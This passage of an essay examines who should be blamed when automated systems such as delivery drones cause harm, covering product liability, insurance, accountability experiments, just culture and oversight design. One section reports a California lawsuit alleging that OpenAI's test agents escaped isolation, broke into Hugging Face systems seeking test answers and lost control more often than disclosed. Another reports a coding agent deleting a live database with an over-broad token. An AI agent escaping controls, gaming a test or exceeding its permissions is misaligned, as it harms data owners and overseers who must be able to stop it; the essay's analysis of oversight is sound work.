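But the rule is awkward for operators who did nothing wrong. The woman generally has to show that Ana committed a legal wrong, such as negligence. If Ana had one second to act, she wasn't negligent, and the claim fails. So the woman's lawyer has a reason to argue that Ana was careless, even if he suspects the flight plan was the real problem. He could instead argue that the company itself planned the flight negligently, but he would need its internal records and probably an expert.

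Vicarious liability does not always protect the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), an English lorry driver reversed into his father, who was also a colleague. The employer's insurers paid the father and then recovered the money from the driver in the employer's name, which the House of Lords allowed. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to make such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, but an operator would be wise to check her own contract.

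#### Paying without proof of fault

Under product liability law, the manufacturer must compensate the woman if a defect in the drone injured her, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so the maker of Matthias's lift couldn't escape liability simply by saying that the lift had taught itself. A court can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply.

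The most important rule for operators is that the manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because somebody else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the drone's navigation was defective and Ana was watching a film, the manufacturer would still owe the woman full compensation, and she could win her claim without mentioning Ana. National law might let the manufacturer recover part of the money from others.

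But the directive doesn't help if the drone had no defect. A drone that drifts once in 10,000 flights may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and short-staffing is the deployer's failing, not a flaw in the product. The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI when a claim depends on fault, but withdrew it. Medsker and Virmani see the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation.

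Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between a system's developer and its deployer. In Ana's case, the same approach would put most of the fault on the developer if it had hidden a weakness in the navigation, but on Ana's company if the developer had explained the weakness and the company had flown over busy streets anyway. Dividing fault is fair to the businesses, but if each pays only its own share and one of them is bankrupt, the victim loses that part of the compensation.

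Some lawyers would stop looking for fault in these cases. Smart and colleagues quote four reasons that the law professor David Vladeck gives for making the creators of driverless vehicles pay regardless of fault. People who are hurt when they are not at fault deserve redress. The creators can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Everyone avoids the expense of lawsuits in which nobody can establish fault, and a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than a "quixotic search" for somebody to blame. Such a rule would also spare victims from having to prove that the operator did anything wrong. In Britain, aircraft owners must already generally pay for injuries to people on the ground, without any proof of negligence.

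#### Sharing the cost

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that making manufacturers pay for every crash could discourage them from building cars that would save lives. They would instead have all users share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who travels in an autonomous car exposes other people to a small risk, and it is mostly luck whose car kills someone. Matthias also mentions taxes and insurance as ways of spreading the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

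With the earlier figures of one drone failure in 10,000 flights and $20,000 of harm per failure, a charge of $2 a flight would cover the cost. Customers would pay slightly more for shampoo, the woman would get her money without a trial, and Ana would owe nothing.

But a flat charge would be unfair to careful companies. If one company's drones fail once in 5,000 flights and another's once in 20,000, the first causes an average of $4 of harm per flight and the second $1. If both fly equally often, a flat charge of $2.50 per flight covers the total, but the careful company pays $1.50 per flight towards the careless one's accidents. An insurer can fix this by basing premiums on each company's record, as car insurers do.

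A good insurance scheme can settle who pays, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this doesn't settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. A rich company may treat compensation as a business expense, and liability doesn't cover risky conduct that happens to hurt no one. Ben, who watched the same film as Ana but while the pavement was empty, would never appear in an insurer's accident figures, and neither would the manager who gave them both six-hour shifts.

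### California against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC, but not anyone who was supposed to be watching the agents.

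The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

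The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew well that its models didn't behave predictably, and treats this as a reason it should have taken more care. Matthias, by contrast, thought that manufacturers couldn't be responsible for machines whose behaviour they couldn't predict. The Attorney General also rejects talk of "rogue" AI, much as Medsker and Virmani reject the idea that an agent's "decision" explains a failure.

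Some of the allegations are about answerability. The state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27 cases. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If it did refuse, OpenAI failed in a duty it would have had even if the attack had been nobody's fault.

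Another allegation concerns an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Whether the reviewers deserve any criticism depends on when the alert reached them and whether they had the authority to end the run, though another account could easily have blamed them. OpenAI would have to answer for the missing automatic stop in any case.

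OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said its customers' data was unaffected. No court has ruled on the allegations.

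The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI if it means that nobody knew how to prevent such an attack, which would make the case more like Simpson and Müller's bridges. But if every laboratory knew about the danger, OpenAI did too, and it could have waited or tested its models under closer supervision. Whether OpenAI is to blame therefore depends largely on which precautions were available in July and why it didn't take them.

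California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher, because California courts can count a separate violation for each person a company misled. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more to prevent another attack than the penalties, and the state can seek such an order without proving that any particular employee was at fault.

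## Does the threat of blame improve oversight, and what else does?

Ana's company might hold her accountable for the sake of future flights, whatever she deserves for the last one. An operator who expects someone to review her recording has a reason to keep watching, and the people under the flight path are safer if she does. This argument depends on whether accountability changes what operators do.

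### Expecting to explain oneself

Much of the evidence comes from simulated flights. In the experiment described earlier, some students had a computer aid that was nearly always right. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

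In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance in an interview afterwards. Depending on the group, the interview would cover overall performance, accuracy, speed or a separate tracking task. Other students weren't accountable for anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are accountable for, and a company that reviews Ana only on deliveries per hour shouldn't expect the review to make her more careful.

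The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through similar tests and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 conference abstract that probably covers some of the same pilots, reports that people who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, but they may also have felt accountable because they were already careful people, in which case threatening other pilots with blame won't do much. These results are a better guide to Ana's case than the student results, because she, like the pilots, already has a job to lose.

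Two smaller studies are broadly consistent with the student experiment. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who weren't held accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, but the interview may not be the reason, because people may try less when they're told that nobody is recording their results. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, so one that lasts for an hour in a laboratory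 may be gone by Ana's second month.

#### Tests with AI systems

In recent experiments with AI, incentives helped only partly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or decline to. When they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, they almost stopped declining. Without a reward for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people who had no AI. With a reward, they consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they still declined much less often than people without it.

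Le and Kunz studied employees who deliberately skip checking an AI's output even when the AI makes systematic errors. They conclude from six experiments with 1,370 people in total that the underlying cause is a lack of accountability for monitoring. Accountability should be best at preventing this kind of failure, because the employee could check and chooses not to. It would help much less with the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle approach and believed that the car would avoid it.

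*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who supervised AI agents that wrote code. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. A stern warning might have made them run more tests, but they needed to know which test to run.

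None of this research shows that harsh punishment improves oversight. Participants faced an interview or stood to earn some money, and nobody risked dismissal or prison. The results are much stronger evidence for answerability than for blame. An experiment by Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, may help separate the effects of the two. About 400 people will forecast product demand with an AI tool, and the researchers will vary who bears the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance and whether people can challenge the AI. The trial runs until December 2027.

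### What the threat costs

Fear of blame can make people cautious in ways that protect only themselves. In 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering tests that the patient didn't need. The figure may be too high, because the doctors were describing their own behaviour during a crisis over insurance costs. Ana can protect herself in the same way by stopping every flight that looks slightly odd.

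The threat of blame may also make Ana less willing to intervene. Sterz and colleagues list accountability among the things that can help or harm an overseer's intentions. An operator who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may leave it alone if she doubts that she could justify the override. Which way Ana leans depends on which mistake her employer punishes more reliably. Every needless stop leaves a record, but most failures to stop a drifting drone hurt nobody, so a company that reacts only to visible events will tend to teach her not to press the button.

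People also hide mistakes when they risk punishment for reporting them. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared teams of nurses at two hospitals, expecting the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors. Those teams had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. A company with no reported near misses may therefore have excellent operators, or operators who are afraid to report them.

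This matters for Ana's job because a company would learn from near misses that its drones drift. If she stops a drone half a metre above someone's head but doesn't report it, because she was slow and doesn't want a reprimand, the planners won't know to change the route.

#### Letting the company off

Blaming operators can also reduce the pressure on the people who could fix the machine. Suppose better sensors would cost Ana's company $150,000 a year and prevent ten accidents a year, each doing $20,000 of harm. If the company pays for all the harm, the sensors save it $200,000 and it should buy them. If it can usually blame the operator and so avoid paying for 40 per cent of the harm, they save it only $120,000 and it won't buy them. The other $80,000 falls on injured people who aren't compensated and operators who lose their jobs.

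The same logic applies between a developer and a deployer. If the developer can blame Ana's company for supervising the drone poorly, the developer has less reason to fix the navigation, even though it could do so for every customer at once.

Uber's response to the Tempe crash shows how much a company can change under pressure. According to the NTSB, it put a second operator back in each car, started monitoring operators in real time, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay before its own software could brake hard. None of these changes required a better operator than Rafaela Vasquez. Uber made them long before she pleaded guilty, under pressure from a death, an investigation and a lot of bad publicity, so her conviction can't have caused them.

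Companies and operators should both feel pressure where both can do something to prevent accidents. If only the company had to pay for accidents, the people it employs might not bother to watch. But pressure on Ana can at most stop her from wasting the few seconds she has, while her employer can be pushed to give her more time to react.

### Just culture

Aviation and medicine have tried to keep some accountability without discouraging staff from reporting mistakes, an approach called "just culture". A 2014 European Union aviation regulation describes this as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for acts or omissions in keeping with their training and experience, but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated".

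The safety consultant David Marx developed a version of just culture for hospitals that distinguishes three kinds of conduct. An employer should console someone who makes an honest slip, coach someone who takes a risky shortcut without recognising the danger, and discipline someone who recklessly takes a serious and unjustified risk, knowing the danger. Ana makes a slip if her mind wanders for four seconds. She takes a shortcut if she stops glancing at the picture when the alarm goes off because the alarm is nearly always wrong and nobody on her shift bothers. Watching a film on duty comes close to recklessness, and just culture would let the company discipline her and Ben equally for it.

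Investigators often tell these apart with a substitution test. They ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If most would, disciplining this operator won't fix much, because her replacement will make the same mistake.

#### Does it produce more reports?

American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA since 1976. The FAA arranged for NASA to run the scheme because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

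The clearest before-and-after figures come from Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially without punishment. The Danish air traffic service received about 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The increase is too large to be explained by more dangerous flying, so controllers must have left many mistakes unreported before the change. Serious accidents are too rare for a year's figures to show whether they fell, but the reports gave the service a chance to fix hazards it might not otherwise have known about.

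Hospitals have found it harder to convince their staff that mistakes won't be held against them. In a 2018 US government report on hospital safety culture, only 47 per cent of answers on this topic were favourable, the lowest score for any topic, although many hospitals had by then adopted just-culture policies.

#### Who decides which it was?

Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues that the important question is who gets to draw the line between an honest mistake and unacceptable conduct. These categories are less clear in practice than on paper, because a manager or prosecutor has to apply them after something has gone wrong, when hindsight bias can make a slip look like recklessness. That person may also have an interest in where the line falls.

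In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, couldn't find a sedative in a computerised drug cabinet. She used the cabinet's override function, took out a paralysing drug by mistake, and missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught admitted the mistake straight away. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

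Her defenders called it a tragic slip in a hospital where nurses often used the override, while prosecutors compared her to a drunk driver. She was at fault because she had a fair opportunity to read the label. But the comparison seems wrong, because a drunk driver chooses to drink, whereas she gave the wrong drug by mistake. American nursing organisations warned that the conviction would discourage others from admitting mistakes. Ana would likewise have reason to stop reporting near misses if prosecutors used her reports against her.

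Just culture also offers little to the injured person, who may see it as an employer forgiving its own staff. The woman with the broken arm should at least be told what happened and be compensated, and the company can do both without punishing Ana. If the company applies the three categories only to operators, it can treat Ana fairly and still never ask whether the person who planned the flight took a reckless risk.

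### A punishment can work and still be unfair

Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, thought the law should excuse people who couldn't have acted otherwise, because threats can't influence them and punishing them is therefore pointless. Hart called this argument a "spectacular non-sequitur". Threatening such people is useless, but punishing them might still deter others, who would otherwise hope to get away with a false excuse. So if punishment does make operators more careful, punishing one who couldn't have stopped the system might still have that effect on others.

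In an invented example, Ana's company has 100 dangerous drifts a year, of which 40 are too short for anybody to stop. Operators stop 45 of the other 60. After the company announces that it will dismiss anyone whose drone drifts into an accident, they stop 52 of the 60. Seven fewer people get hurt, but 48 operators lose their jobs, including 40 who could not have stopped the drift.

The company could investigate each accident and dismiss only operators who had time to act. This would deter carelessness somewhat less if a few careless operators talked their way out of dismissal. Suppose this policy prevents five injuries and the harsher one prevents seven. The harsher policy then prevents two more injuries, but 40 people lose their jobs for something they couldn't help.

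Two injuries matter, but the company has other ways to prevent them, such as flying more slowly, and it can hardly claim that it must sacrifice blameless staff when it hasn't tried those. Even if it had no alternative, the benefit to passers-by wouldn't make the 40 operators guilty of anything. A company could perhaps defend moving them to other work as a regrettable safety measure, but it couldn't honestly tell them or their next employers that they had failed.

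### From a named overseer to a working veto

Employers can make the operators' job possible instead of frightening them. Each of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, introduced at the start, depends on things an employer can change.

An operator has causal power only if she can stop the drone, fly it by hand or send it into an emergency routine. Time pressure can take this power away, since nobody may be able to press a button in time if it helps only for a split second. Sterz and colleagues also mention real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. If a company reprimands Ana for needless stops, pressing her button becomes an unattractive option too.

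Operators can better understand what a system is doing when its display shows what matters and their training includes real errors, which teach them what a failure looks like. Telling them how often the system fails may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce people's tendency to pick up an AI's bias. Forming their own view before seeing the machine's answer can also help, though this is more practical for a benefits officer than for a drone operator who has three seconds to decide.

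Exhaustion and dull work weaken an operator's self-control. So does what psychologists call learned carelessness, which develops when skipping checks has no bad consequences for a while. Conflicts of role weaken fitting intentions. If Ana earns a bonus for punctual deliveries, her employer is paying her to pursue a goal that is incompatible with her oversight role.

Sterz and colleagues drew these influences from existing research and don't claim the list is complete. The list shows what to look for, but not how much difference each change would make.

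#### Able to act, with nothing useful to do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split the problem of intervening into two parts. "Oversight capability" covers whether the person has the authority, skill, willingness and understanding to act, and whether she and her colleagues know who is supposed to do what. "Intervention feasibility" covers whether the action is available in the situation and would address the risk at an acceptable effort and cost. Markus Langer and his co-author Kevin Baum also worked on the four conditions, so the framework develops that account rather than independently supporting it.

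The division is useful because employers like to work on the first half, the operator's ability. They can send Ana on another course, and she will come back more capable, but the drift will still last one second. Training an operator to make an intervention that isn't feasible wastes money, and it makes her look more blameworthy after the next accident.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend separate layers of oversight. While Ana watches single flights, somebody else should look for patterns across thousands of them and be able to change the design, and a third person should check that the company meets its legal duties. When Ana sees a danger she can't deal with, such as a street where drones always drift, she should be able to pass it to the second layer. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.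 In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people were formally in charge of oversight, so each might leave problems to the other. These trials show that the template can expose bad plans, but not yet that it reduces accidents.

#### Something milder than stopping

Systems can also give operators better choices than letting the machine run or shutting it down. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change after which the system takes over again. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car might pause it while small children walk past, steer for a while herself, or tell it to turn sooner this time because of a tree. The system should make such changes quick to start and easy to undo, and make it obvious when the automation has resumed.

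Ana could likewise hold the drone in the air for ten seconds, fly it sideways or keep it farther from the pavement for one delivery. In the earlier example, stopping a flight cost $300, so Ana was right to ignore an alarm that was real only 1 time in 102. If a short pause costs $5 and prevents the same $20,000 of harm, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a failure exceeds 1 in 4,000. She should then pause at every alarm, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether she was right to take the risk.

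Herrmann's work is conceptual, and his examples illustrate his argument without testing it. He also thinks interventions should be rare. If Ana has to pause fifty flights a shift, her employer should fix the drone or the alarm.

### What Ana's employer could measure

An employer could turn all this into provisions that an outsider can check. The evidence for some is much better than for others.

#### Stopping times

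The company could stage faults, like those in the earlier section on reaction times, and measure the time from the first visible sign of trouble until the drone is safe. It needs to stage enough of them to trust the result. If 60 staged faults all end safely, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent, because operators who failed one time in twenty would pass all 60 tests only about 5 per cent of the time. Twenty tests would be far too few to support that conclusion.

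Any estimate of how long an operator has to intervene must be based on the machine's speed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS that deleted the company's live database and all the backups on the same storage in about nine seconds. The agent had used an access token meant for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete data. A person reading along might have needed most of those nine seconds to understand what was happening. A stopping-time test would have shown that PocketOS should rely on narrower permissions and separate backups rather than on a person reacting in time.

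#### Drills with planted failures

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners in practice and measures how many they catch.

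If one flight in 10,000 fails and Ana watches 50 flights a shift, she will see a real failure about once every 200 shifts. Two simulated drifts a shift would give her about 400 drills for every real failure. The company would have to ensure that a drill never hides a real drift and that operators don't start to assume every drift is a drill. It should also plant failures that are hard to see, since the people in *Looks Fine to Me* actively tested code but still missed the defects that ordinary tests didn't reveal.

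#### Limits on workload

The same time constraint limits how many drones Ana can watch. She has three seconds to act and needs 2.5 to respond, which leaves half a second to spare. If she looks at each screen for one second in turn, even a second drone would leave the first unwatched for too long. If the drones flew at half the speed, she would have eight seconds to act, 5.5 of them to spare, and could in theory watch six drones. A sensible limit would be lower, because she may tire and two drones may fail together.

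Research on attention supports short spells of watching, though it doesn't establish the right length. British air traffic controllers normally take a half-hour break after at most two hours, which would be a reasonable starting point for Ana. Her targets matter too, because productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly instead of thinking about it, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

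#### Authority to stop without penalty

Ana's employer should say in writing that she may stop any flight she honestly believes is dangerous, and that no manager will punish her if she is wrong. Toyota has long let assembly workers pull a cord that calls for help and can stop the line. Such practice offers some support for giving operators similar authority, as do the Danish reports, which suggest that people behave differently once they stop expecting punishment. Neither shows how many accidents this authority prevents. Sterz and colleagues' suggestion that having to file reports discourages overrides is also a hypothesis, but an employer could easily act on it by requiring as much paperwork for ignoring an alarm as for stopping a flight.

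An operator could abuse this protection by stopping every flight to make her work easier. To deal with that, the company can have reviewers look at what she saw, without telling them how the flights ended, and ask her about any stops they can find no reason for.

#### Logs of what she could see

Judging Ana requires more than a log of the drone's movements. The company should also record what her screen showed and how delayed it was, which alarms sounded, how many drones she was overseeing, when she pressed the button and when the drone received the signal. She should be able to get a copy, because the company may prefer an account in which she had plenty of time to stop the drone.

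Such records are mainly useful afterwards. Showing an operator more of a machine's activity while she works doesn't necessarily help her catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent that operates a computer. People who were shown a long list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that stated the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

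#### Taking the person out

An employer that tests all this honestly may find that the operator adds nothing. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people whose software left them only one action decided better and faster than people who had two, four or six. People with two options did not do detectably better than people with six. On the flights that could be saved, the experiment's software always kept the right action available. Real software won't always do that. But if a drone could choose that well, its makers should let it brake by itself. Making Ana confirm the only available action would slow the drone down and record her as the person who decided.
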